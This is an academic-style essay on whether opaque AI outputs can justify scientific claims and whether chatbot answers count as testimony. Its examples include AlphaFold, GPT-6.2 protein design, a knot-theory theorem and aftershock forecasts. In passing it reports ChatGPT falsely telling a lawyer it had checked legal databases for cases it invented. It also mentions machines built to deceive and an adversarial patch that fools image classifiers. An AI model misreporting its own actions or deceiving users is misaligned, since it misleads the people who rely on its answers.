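In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi says that scientists should use opaque AI systems to generate ideas, but not to justify them. His main argument has four steps.

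1. Most of the AI systems that scientists use are opaque.
2. Methods of justification must be transparent, so that other scientists can examine and reproduce them.
3. Nobody can say how an opaque system reached its output. The fact that the system produced an idea therefore does not justify the idea, even in part.
4. Scientists should restrict opaque systems to discovery and test their outputs by established methods.

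Mizrahi also argues from the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea true or false merely because of where it came from. Examples would be rejecting relativity because of Einstein's background and accepting a protein structure merely because AlphaFold produced it. On this view, the fact that a computer produced an idea is no reason to believe or dismiss it. Mizrahi offers the rule as a preliminary guideline and expects it to loosen if AI systems become explainable.

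He sometimes overstates his conclusion. At one point he writes that the outputs of opaque systems cannot be tested or confirmed, but he also tells scientists to test and confirm them. His view must rest on the second position, because a crystallographer can check a predicted structure without knowing anything about AlphaFold. So opacity at most prevents the system's own working from justifying its output.

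Even this weaker claim does not follow from opacity. Mizrahi allows that if Kekulé's dream had any bearing on the structure of benzene, chemists should assess dreaming as a method of justification. He rejects dreams as a method because they are unreliable and scientists do not accept them, not because nobody can see how they work. Suppose a chemist dreamed of a hundred molecular structures, her colleagues tested them all, and 95 were correct. They would have no idea how she did it, but they would have good reason to take her next dream seriously. AlphaFold is much more like this chemist than like Kekulé.

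The argument can't be defended by appealing to the genetic fallacy. A source's past accuracy is highly relevant to whether its next answer is true, unlike Einstein's background, which had no bearing on the truth of his theories.

Opacity still matters because it makes it harder to tell whether past success will carry over to new kinds of cases. If the chemist's successes all involved small molecules, her colleagues could not say whether her talent extends to large ones. People who understand a method can often predict where it will fail. With an opaque system, they depend more on testing it in each kind of case and on what they already know about the subject. Opacity can therefore be a good reason to want more evidence, but it does not by itself show that a system's output has no justification.

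### Where a test supplies the grounds

Mizrahi's rule works best for outputs that are usually wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger protein. Specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped select which designs to test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9 per cent) showed evidence of binding to their targets.

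A success rate of one in nine can make a design worth testing, but it is a poor reason to believe that the design works. Before the tests, anyone who believed that a particular design would bind would probably have been wrong. Afterwards, researchers had measurements showing which 35 did. They could not have learned this from GPT-6.2's reasoning, which had also produced the unsuccessful designs.

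The rate depended greatly on the task. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the models also redesigned the parts of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that attach to a target. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70 per cent) bound. A researcher could reasonably expect any one of these sequences to work, but since three in ten failed, she would still need to test it before treating the matter as settled. AlphaFold's most confident predictions are right far more often, so it is much less obvious that they need a separate test.

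### A theorem about knots

In 2023, the philosopher Eamon Duede defended a more moderate view than Mizrahi's. He agrees that opacity causes trouble when scientists present a network's output as a finding. But scientists often use an output only to decide what to investigate, and then justify their conclusion in another way. Opacity doesn't undermine that justification, because the network plays no part in it. Duede also accepts that a network's success on new data supports its outputs. He thinks this support usually falls short of a scientific discipline's standard for findings but is enough to make a line of research worth pursuing.

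His better example comes from knot theory, which studies closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe these knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others are algebraic, and a team of mathematicians and AI researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected. They trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from a knot's geometric invariants. Its accuracy was about 78 per cent, well above chance, so there probably was a connection.

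The team then measured how strongly the predictions depended on each input. Three inputs mattered most, and they came from two geometric quantities, λ and μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part of a complex number. They conjectured a relation between a knot's slope and its signature, found knots that broke the first version, revised it, and proved the revised version.

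The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network turned out to have been badly trained. A critic might say that measuring the importance of the inputs was a way of looking inside the network, so the network was not fully opaque. Duede replies that the mathematicians already understood the inputs and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations.

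This case fits the view, since a machine helped to suggest an idea and people justified it. But mathematics no longer always works this way, because AI systems now sometimes supply the proof as well as the conjecture.

### A forecast of aftershocks

Duede's other example is less convincing than it once was. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cubes five kilometres on a side. For each cube, the network received 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. It then estimated whether the cube would have an aftershock within a year.

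The usual measure for such a forecast is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.849 on earthquakes that were not in its training data. Coulomb failure stress change, a widely used physical criterion, scored 0.583.

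The figures Duede relies on are correct, but they need context. Most cubes have no aftershocks, so a forecast can rank cubes well and still raise many false alarms. Only 6 per cent of the cubes that the network marked as likely to have aftershocks had any, compared with 3 per cent for the Coulomb criterion. The Coulomb criterion is also a weak baseline, since *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes its score as near random.

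DeVries and colleagues also compared the network's forecast with simple measures of stress. Three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, each accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealised earthquake. Duede regarded this result as the discovery. In his account, the network led geophysicists to quantities they had not considered relevant, and they could then justify an improved theory without relying on the network.

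The history does not fit that account. DeVries and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had successfully used several such quantities, and they claimed only one of the three as new. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, pointed out that DeVries and colleagues had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from the simple measures in 2017, before they published the network.

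Mignan and Broccardo then reproduced the network's result and matched it with a model that amounts to a single artificial neuron. The original network had 13,451 adjustable numbers, and theirs had two. They did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86, when they gave up calculated stress altogether and used two quantities that are easier to measure:

Pr(aftershocks) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*])),

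where *r* is the distance from the rupture and *d* is the average distance the fault slipped, both in metres. For a slip of one metre, the formula gives 0.71 at ten kilometres and 0.33 at fifty. (These scores are useful for ranking cubes but are far too high as real probabilities.) The formula says that aftershocks are more likely close to the rupture and after a larger slip, which seismologists hardly needed a deep network to tell them. A version of the criticism appeared in *Nature*, which had published the original paper, as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019).

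Duede could answer that his general point still holds. Whether the stress measures are justified depends on their own tests, and they are no less accurate because the network was unnecessary. But the case no longer shows a network making a discovery. It also suggests that opacity can cause problems even when an output only guides research, because using a large network made it harder to see that a very simple pattern accounted for the predictions.

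The dispute also shows how easily people can use the word "discovery" to excuse weak testing. Another critic, Rajiv Shah, complained to *Nature* of data leakage, meaning that information from the test cases had entered the training data. In Towards Data Science's *Stand Up for Best Practices*, he quotes the journal's answer that the paper was mainly using machine learning as a "tool to extract insight into the natural world". Synced (2019) quotes a similar reply from DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade, who said that their goal was insight into aftershock patterns and that they had achieved it. Yet they also wrote in their paper that the network forecasts aftershocks more accurately than the classic criterion. That claim needs a sound test, however useful the network was as a source of ideas.

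### Using an output that nobody has tested

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026) replies to Duede that scientists cannot neatly separate discovery from justification. They choose a tool for generating hypotheses partly because of its record and partly because theory gives them reason to expect it to work. AlphaFold's developers, for instance, gave theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before anyone had tested it on a large scale. Rathkopf also argues that catching a system's errors is more than a precaution because it makes the whole process more reliable, and reliabilists hold that reliability turns true belief into knowledge.

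Duede can accept much of this, since he says that scientists appraise a network's outputs before deciding whether to pursue them. Rathkopf also overstates Duede's position by presenting him as saying that AI is fundamentally a tool for discovery. Duede says only that scientists can use opaque systems this way, and he grants that people sometimes treat the outputs as findings.

Drug discovery poses a bigger difficulty for Duede. A team that designs molecules to fit an untested AlphaFold structure uses the prediction as a premise. If the molecules later behave as intended, that is some evidence for the structure. Until then, the team's only reason to accept the structure is that AlphaFold is usually right about such proteins. Duede's account of discovery does not cover this use, and his standard for findings would usually require the team to know more about how the network works.

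Archaeologists sometimes face AI outputs that nobody can test directly. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn discuss IberianVoxel, a system that models in 3D how broken Iberian pots might have looked when whole. They also imagine a more advanced system, AlphaPot, which performs very well on pots whose original shape is known. Archaeologists give it a scan of a pot whose missing pieces have never been found, and it returns a detailed reconstruction. The details would help an expert say where and when the pot was made.

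If the reconstruction is only a hypothesis, archaeologists should look for evidence that it is right before they rely on it. If it is evidence, they can already use it to support further claims, for example that two communities traded with each other. Khosrowi and Finn compare the reconstruction with things archaeologists accept as evidence, such as a similar unbroken pot from the same layer of soil or an expert's judgement.

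They defend a modest answer and explore a bolder one. The modest answer is based on Wendy Parker's idea that a computer simulation can be higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence exists. AlphaPot's training data contain facts about thousands of pots that bear on the missing pieces. An archaeologist who has never seen those data, or could not work out their implications, can learn something new from the reconstruction.

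The bolder answer is that AlphaPot creates synthetic evidence, which is new even to people who have all the training data but cannot find the relevant pattern in them. This depends on the disputed view that a pattern comes into existence only when something picks it out and represents it. Someone who thinks the pattern was in the pots all along will say that AlphaPot merely found it. Khosrowi and Finn present the bolder answer as a sketch, limit it to the historical sciences, and add that scholars would still have to interpret synthetic evidence as they do any other kind.

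Even the modest answer counts against a strict division of labour. If AlphaPot has a good record on similar pots, its reconstruction gives an archaeologist some reason to believe that the missing handle was on the left. She can use that belief in later arguments, although she should not count the reconstruction and the scans behind it as independent pieces of evidence. The reconstruction is therefore a candidate that already has some support, and how much depends on AlphaPot's record.

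Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, reject the division of labour for the opposite reason. They worry less about untested outputs that deserve belief than about those that are accepted without deserving it. They start from a sketch in a 1952 letter by Einstein. In the sketch, scientists begin with experience, jump by intuition to general principles, deduce testable statements from them, and compare those statements with experience. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that AI systems now contribute at every step, including the tests. They therefore tell researchers not to read the sketch as a scheme in which AI makes discoveries and people justify them.

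In ordinary research, people can come to rely on an AI suggestion without ever deciding to. A speculative mechanism becomes the reason for choosing a measurement, or a suggested method becomes the code that analyses the data. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the checks still outstanding at that point "verification debt". They propose that researchers stop at important decisions, state the claim, challenge it, look for assumptions and alternatives, examine the evidence, and record whether they accept, revise, reject or defer the claim.

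Celik and Al-Hashimi work through the example of an imaginary team whose AI-designed robot controller outperforms an existing one in simulation. When the team stops to check, it finds that nobody had tuned the existing controller as carefully. The aftershock case had a similar weakness, since the new method looked impressive only when compared with a weak one. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not yet tested whether their procedure improves research, but they describe experiments that could.

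They also hold that AI can help justify its own claims but cannot provide the final justification for them. One reason is that a model's criticism of its own output is no substitute for checking a source or making an observation. That is true, but a self-driving laboratory, in which AI designs experiments and robots carry them out, does make observations. Celik and Al-Hashimi reply that even a confirmed prediction leaves questions that call for accountable human judgement. Their requirement is therefore largely about who answers for a claim, and a claim could have excellent evidence before any person has agreed to answer for it.

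### Three meanings of "good grounds"

These writers disagree partly because they expect different things from good grounds. When someone says that an AI output becomes knowledge once people have good grounds for it, the phrase could mean any of the following:

- People have reasons for the claim itself. A crystallographer has X-ray data that reveal the protein's shape, and the mathematicians have a proof of their theorem about knots.
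- People have reasons to trust the source. A biologist has seen no data on this particular protein, but she knows how well AlphaFold has done on others.
- The belief comes from a reliable process, even if nobody has any reasons to offer. A student believes the database entry without knowing why the database is reliable, and it is in fact reliable.

Mizrahi requires reasons for the claim itself, and quotes the motto of the Royal Society, *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it". Scientists who followed the motto literally would know very little. The crystallographer relies on software to turn her measurements into a structure, and on published work that she has never repeated, so her reasons for the claim include reasons to trust these sources. Unlike the biologist's evidence, hers concerns this protein and could have shown that the prediction was wrong. Her evidence therefore bears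 more directly on the claim, but it is hard to see why that should mean that only she can know it.

Counting reasons to trust a source as justification is closer to how scientists work, and people still play an essential part. The biologist must know something about AlphaFold's record and believe the prediction because of it. This version of the candidate view is easier to defend than Mizrahi's, but it gives up his rule, because an opaque system with a good record could contribute to justification.

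Rathkopf writes that a user can gain knowledge through a reliable process without knowing that the process is reliable. People need evidence of reliability when they build and improve such a process, but on his account each user does not need that evidence. "Grounds" is then a slightly misleading word, because a person's grounds are normally reasons or evidence that she has. Someone who agrees with Rathkopf no longer requires human beings to have grounds, and requires only that their beliefs have the right sort of cause.

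### A result that nobody reads until Friday

Suppose that by Monday an automated laboratory has correctly predicted a protein's shape, confirmed the prediction with X-ray measurements, and saved the prediction and measurements in a file. Nobody opens the file until Friday, when a biologist called Ana reads it. Who knows the protein's shape on Wednesday?

If knowing a claim requires reasons for the claim itself, no human being knows on Wednesday that the prediction is true. The X-ray data would be an excellent reason to believe it, but nobody has seen them.

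The answer is the same if a person needs only reasons to trust the source. Ben, the engineer who built the laboratory, has strong evidence that its results are nearly always right. On Wednesday he has good reason to believe that whatever is in the new file is probably true. He still has no idea what shape the protein is, just as someone can know that an encyclopedia is accurate without knowing what is in its entry on Burundi.

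Under reliabilism, a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, but on Wednesday no person yet has a belief about the shape. The only possible knower is the laboratory's own AI system, which may have known the shape since Monday if it has beliefs. If it has none, nobody knows the shape.

So on all three readings, no human knows the shape on Wednesday. The readings differ only about Friday, when the answer depends on what Ana does and what she already knows.

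| What "good grounds" requires | Wednesday | Friday: Ana believes the result but knows nothing about the laboratory | Friday: she also knows its record | Friday: she examines the X-ray data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the claim itself | No person knows | She does not know | She does not know | She knows |
| Reasons to trust the source | No person knows | She does not know | She knows | She knows |
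| A reliable process | No person knows, though the AI system might | She knows | She knows | She knows |

The Wednesday example fits the candidate view, because the result is true and well supported but no person knows it. It also fits a theory that requires no human grounds, for the simpler reason that no person believes the result yet. The example therefore does not show that human grounds are necessary. To test that, one has to look at Friday, when Ana believes the result and may or may not have reasons for it.

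The example also shows that the phrase "becomes knowledge" is ambiguous when applied to an output. It can mean that a person comes to know the output, which cannot happen before Friday, or that the output stops being a mere proposal and has strong evidence behind it, which happened on Monday. Khosrowi and Finn might object to the Monday date, because they hold that evidence is always evidence to someone. But many biologists could have understood the data on Wednesday if they had opened the file, and the data did not become any stronger when Ana read it.

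An untested minibinder from GPT-6.2 and the file on Wednesday are therefore candidates in very different senses. The minibinder still has to be tested and will probably fail, while the file has already passed its test and only needs to be read. By Wednesday the laboratory could even have used the shape to choose its next experiment, before any person knew what the shape was.

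## Whether learning from an AI is like being told or like reading an instrument

Ana learned the protein's shape from a file that an automated laboratory had saved, which is much like reading a thermometer. Many people instead type a question to a chatbot and get an answer in sentences, which is more like asking a colleague. Epistemologists distinguish testimony, which is learning something from someone's saying so, from instrument-based belief, which comes from reading a device. The difference matters because a speaker's training and honesty may help justify what the hearer believes. A thermometer has neither, so its user may have to supply all the justification herself.

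Suppose Leo, who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. It answers that the combination raises his risk of serious bleeding. The answer is true and Leo believes it. Whether he knows it depends partly on what learning from testimony requires, and philosophers have three main accounts of that.

### Three accounts of testimony

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think that testimony has no authority of its own. A hearer needs independent reasons to think that the speaker is right, and those reasons ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. If Leo had asked a pharmacist, his reasons might be that pharmacists train for years, that they can lose their licence for bad advice, and that this one has given him good advice before. On this view the source need not be a person, so Leo could be justified in believing the chatbot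 if he knew that it had done well in tests on drug interactions. If he knows only that it has been right about recipes, his reasons are much weaker.

Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Small children learn a great deal this way, long before they can assess anyone's record. On this view, Leo needs no evidence about the pharmacist. Whether he needs any about the chatbot depends on what justifies this default. Reid thought people naturally tend to speak the truth, and a machine doesn't obviously share that tendency. But if the default is justified by the hearer's ability to notice and reject bad testimony, it could cover any source whose mistakes Leo can notice.

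Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes a talk in which the philosopher Adam Carter defended this second version for ChatGPT. Iizuka adds a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that a chatbot's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then

Pr(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

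If the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the resulting beliefs are true. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a good judge. But if Leo cannot tell true claims about drugs from false ones, *b* is 0.5 and only 60 per cent of his beliefs are true, so his judgement adds nothing. He is a poor judge of the answer for the same reason he is asking, which is that he doesn't know the subject. Iizuka also warns that a chatbot's mistakes may lack the signs that give away a mistaken or dishonest person.

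The third account is the assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman have defended. On this view, telling someone something is like giving one's word. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and invites the hearer to rely on her, and this entitles him to believe it. If Leo's sister asks how he knows about the bleeding, he can send her to the pharmacist, who owes them an explanation.

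A chatbot can produce the sentence "I am sure about this" and defend the claim, but nobody can hold it responsible if the claim is false. So on the assurance view, the chatbot has not told Leo anything. He may still know about the bleeding, but not by testimony. The company that runs the chatbot could in principle vouch for its answers, though companies more often warn users to check anything important.

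### Thermometers and messengers

Sanford Goldberg has done the most to distinguish testimony from instruments. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) traces how his position changed. Goldberg first held that relying on a thermometer is "only as epistemically good as your own grounds for so relying", such as its past accuracy or the reputation of its maker. When a hearer relies on a person, how well founded the belief is depends on the speaker's conduct as well as the hearer's, whereas a thermometer can cause a belief but has no conduct to assess. If the pharmacist was guessing, for example, Leo's belief is less well founded than he has any reason to suspect.

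Billy Wheeler objects that the rules for speakers are not the rules for believers. He imagines Jim, who steals a diamond, and Jill, who buys it and asks no questions. Both do wrong, but Jim's guilt does not pass to Jill. Wheeler thinks that a speaker's faults, in the same way, do not pass to the hearer, so it doesn't matter that a machine has none. But even if Jill bought the diamond innocently, she would not own it, because Jim stole it. A hearer could likewise be blameless and still lack knowledge because of what the speaker did.

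Goldberg later conceded that instrument makers follow standards, which give users legitimate expectations. He still saw a difference, because testimony comes from cognitive processes in a person, while the processes in an instrument are merely causal. Freiman and Miller reply that this assumes the point in dispute. A further difference is that nobody vouches for a particular reading. Penny vouches for the claim that the clinic is open when she tells Sam so, but when Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the manufacturer has vouched only for the thermometer in general, not for the reading of 38.2°C.

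Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a police constable who wants to know how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Her reply, "I'm fine", comes back along the same chain. If the constable objects that Betty was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on the message. So human testifiers are sometimes responsible only for passing a message on accurately, as an instrument's maker might be.

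The story works because Betty is at the far end of the chain and vouches for her own health. Nobody fills that role for Leo's chatbot. Pharmacologists wrote many of the texts it was trained on, but the chatbot composed a new sentence that none of them vouched for. The comparison would fit better if the chatbot had copied a warning word for word from the leaflet in the ibuprofen box.

Chatbots are also unusual instruments. Freiman and Miller stress that clocks and thermometers stay accurate only because people maintain them. Official time, for example, is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which specialists compare and adjust when they drift apart. Early users found that water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and it took a long series of corrections to make them agree. The people who maintain a clock know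 what to compare because it measures only one thing, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost everything. Correcting its answers about warfarin may not improve its answers about insulin.

### New categories

Neither comparison fits well, so some philosophers have proposed a category in between. Freiman and Miller call theirs quasi-testimony. A machine's output in words counts as quasi-testimony if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that resembles testimony, and if it meets a standard like the one that would apply to a human speaker. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies because it does the same job in the same words as an employee's announcement, but an MRI scan does not because it is not in words.

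They kept the "quasi" because of four differences between machines and people. Machines did not make jokes, could not move easily between contexts, made different kinds of mistakes from people, and lacked moral worth. They expected these differences to last as long as machines ran on digital code, but added that they might turn out to be wrong. Chatbots now joke and change the subject with ease, so the first two differences have largely gone. Chatbots still make strange mistakes, and people disagree about whether they have moral worth.

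Freiman went on to propose a separate category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source in the form of sentences. Iizuka complains that this is only a label until someone explains when such beliefs are justified. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives a fuller definition of a related idea. A person gains knowledge of *p* by AI-testimony if

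1. the output states *p*, or the person can infer *p* from it,
2. an AI system generated the output and delivered it without direct human involvement,
3. receiving it feels similar to receiving human testimony, and
4. *p* is true.

The second condition excludes a recorded station announcement and a phone reading a brother's text message aloud. Leo's answer about ibuprofen meets all four conditions. But the same answer would also meet them if it came from a chatbot that picked its medical advice at random and happened to be right. The definition has no condition that excludes luck, so it cannot be a full account of knowledge from AI. The third condition is also an odd thing for knowledge to depend on. Freiman mentions chatbots whose text appears slowly, as if someone were typing. The delay makes the experience more human, but it gives Leo no better reason to believe the answer.

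Others want to drop the "quasi" altogether, and the ability to deceive is important to their case. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot really assert anything, because assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes. On his view, a machine that prints something false has merely broken down. Philip Nickel replied that designers can build insincerity in. For example, a call centre's recording may tell a caller that he is third in line because the designers think this number will keep him waiting. Wheeler adds that people in game experiments treated robots as human players when the robots were deceptive.

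*How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) also uses an argument from deception, and concludes that AI systems can testify and that the notion of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. *Can Machines Testify?* (Cummins, 2026), a student paper from Ursinus College, argues that requiring a human or living testifier reflects an intuitive bias rather than anything testimony needs. It adds that the question matters because theories of testimonial justification cannot help chatbot users if chatbots do not testify.

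Even if these defences succeed, they show less than they seem to. An ability to deceive may make a machine more like a speaker, but it also gives Leo a new reason to be careful. It also does not make the machine answerable for what it produces, so the assurance view would still exclude it.

### How the hearer treats the answer

Iizuka thinks the search for the right category should instead start with what the hearer does with the output, and he proposes to classify beliefs on that basis. A hearer who takes the output at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who works out something else from it regards the source as an instrument.

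His simplest example is a clock that its owner always sets ten minutes fast. When it shows 1:55, she believes it is 1:45. People can treat speakers the same way. According to a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the crash of 1929 because a shoeshine boy had recommended buying stocks. Kennedy did not believe the boy, but took his advice as a sign that the market was about to fall.

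Iizuka's own use of ChatGPT was similar. When he had it translate philosophy into Japanese, it often chose the wrong word for a technical term. For example, it translated "defeat", which in epistemology means the undermining of a justification by new evidence, as a word for losing a battle. Because the mistakes followed a pattern, he could correct them and get a good translation. Learning from a source in this way requires the source to be stable, the user to have good reason to think it is, and the method of correction to be reliable. The source doesn't have to be right. You can work out the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

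This kind of use suits chatbots better than people. A user can ask a chatbot the same question twenty times to learn how it goes wrong, which would be rude to do to a colleague, and millions of users can compare notes about the same chatbot. Iizuka's proposal also explains why both comparisons seem right. A pharmacist who knows that a chatbot exaggerates drug risks can use it as an instrument and discount its warnings, while Leo treats the same chatbot as a testifier.

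However, Leo cannot gain a right to trust the chatbot just by taking it at face value. Otherwise, the least careful users would have the easiest route to knowledge. Iizuka avoids this result by making the status of face-value beliefs depend on how reliable the chatbot is and how well the user can filter its answers, but users like Leo usually cannot judge either one.

### Whether the answer means anything

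All these proposals assume that the chatbot's sentence means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it does not, because words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She means the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, and the speaker's intentions help to determine which language she is speaking. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in British English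 and another in Canadian English.

They require only that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to use the word, not that she has a conscious intention. For the second premise, they argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and the software gives "bat" the same number whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. They add that the model learns only how tokens follow one another and selects the next one partly at random.

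The point about "bat" holds only for the first stage of processing. In later stages, the network combines each token with its context, so its internal representation of "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a model could not distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't prove that the model has intentions.

The best reply to the first premise comes from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They describe Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on a bad website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model's training texts also come from people who use "Peano" for Peano, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the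 model's use of the name can refer to him too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They quote Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. But Kripke's example shows only that a new intention can break the link with earlier use, not that keeping the link requires a separate intention. When a chatbot answers a question about Peano, nothing has given the name a new use.

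Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about copies, because a copier preserves a text that already has a meaning. But they object that a language model is not sensitive to meaning at all. If English words had meant different things but occurred in the same patterns, training would have produced the same model. A photocopier is also insensitive to meaning, yet they agree that its copies have meaning. So insensitivity to meaning cannot by itself make a model's outputs meaningless. Their objection needs to rely instead on the fact that a model, unlike a copier, writes new sentences.

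Even if they are right, Leo can still learn about the bleeding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. A reader who asks about flying mammals and gets an answer about bats will naturally take it to be about the animal, and may learn something true. But the outputs assert nothing, so they are not testimony, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how a reader gains knowledge from them.

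Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already developed a similar idea in more detail. He thinks that using a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby. His main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a fiction, like someone who cries at a play, and wanted privacy.

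People can learn about the real world from make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine a boot in order to find the town. Mallory describes using a pocket calculator in the same way. The user pretends to ask it a question, and learns the sum because the marks on the screen reliably match the right answer. A Ouija board can support the same kind of game, but its messages don't reliably match the facts.

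So the make-believe explains how people interpret the output, but reliability is what makes it worth believing. Mallory acknowledges this when he leaves it to others to work out which chatbots to trust. He may also be too generous in describing users as pretending. He argues that the alternative would be mass delusion, which he finds implausible, but most of the American adults in the survey that Millière and Buckner cite attributed some conscious experience to ChatGPT. Leo, who wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen, probably isn't pretending anything.

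### Judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five ways people ordinarily decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

He thinks authority fails because a chatbot models only language and has no concern for the truth. In 2023, two American lawyers submitted a court document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Style fails because language models have learned to write like experts. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can write like one and still get the physics wrong.

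Checking whether an answer is plausible only helps to rule answers out. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science named after three philosophers. One answer named them as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong. But if the answer had named a Rudner and a Douglas, a reader who knew nothing else could not have told whether the rest was true.

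People also test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. This works with human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. The test failed with ChatGPT, which gave good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic closely related to the thesis, but terrible answers about the thesis itself. The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus replies that asking several chatbots adds little, and that someone who will consult better sources anyway doesn't need the chatbot.

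His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and some are out of date. Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they use, so a lawyer can follow the link to check whether a case exists. This also weakens his point about consulting several sources, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If Leo follows a link to the ibuprofen leaflet and reads the warning himself, he has excellent grounds for believing it, and the chatbot has mainly helped him find the leaflet.

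The problem with testing a source on familiar topics is harder to fix. GPT-4o's stated confidence did not indicate which tasks it did badly, so a user who tested it on trivia would have had no warning about its arithmetic. Magnus asks for a reason to trust a chatbot that the user can explain clearly, and thinks that habits developed for other sources do not supply one. He does not conclude that nobody should ever trust a chatbot.

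### Trust between scientists

Scientists face the same problem, because no member of a large research team can check everything the others do. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that much scientific knowledge therefore rests on trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this the necessary trust view and thinks opaque AI undermines it.

The argument depends on Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. A person may be disappointed when a shelf he relies on breaks, but he can be betrayed only by someone he trusts. Scientists trust their colleagues in this stronger sense, expecting them not to invent data or steal ideas, and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to take. Peer review and careful records reduce the need for such trust, but they also depend on the honesty of reviewers and record-keepers.

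On this view, scientists can use an instrument they do not understand if they trust someone who does. A biologist need not know how her microscope works, because its engineers know and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems do not allow for this kind of trust, because they are opaque even to their developers, so no one can take full, informed responsibility for them. The systems cannot take responsibility for themselves either. Scientists depend on them as they would on a colleague, but can only rely on them, not trust them.

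She illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful, round patch that anyone could print. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. People would never make this mistake, so the checks science has developed for human error would not have caught it.

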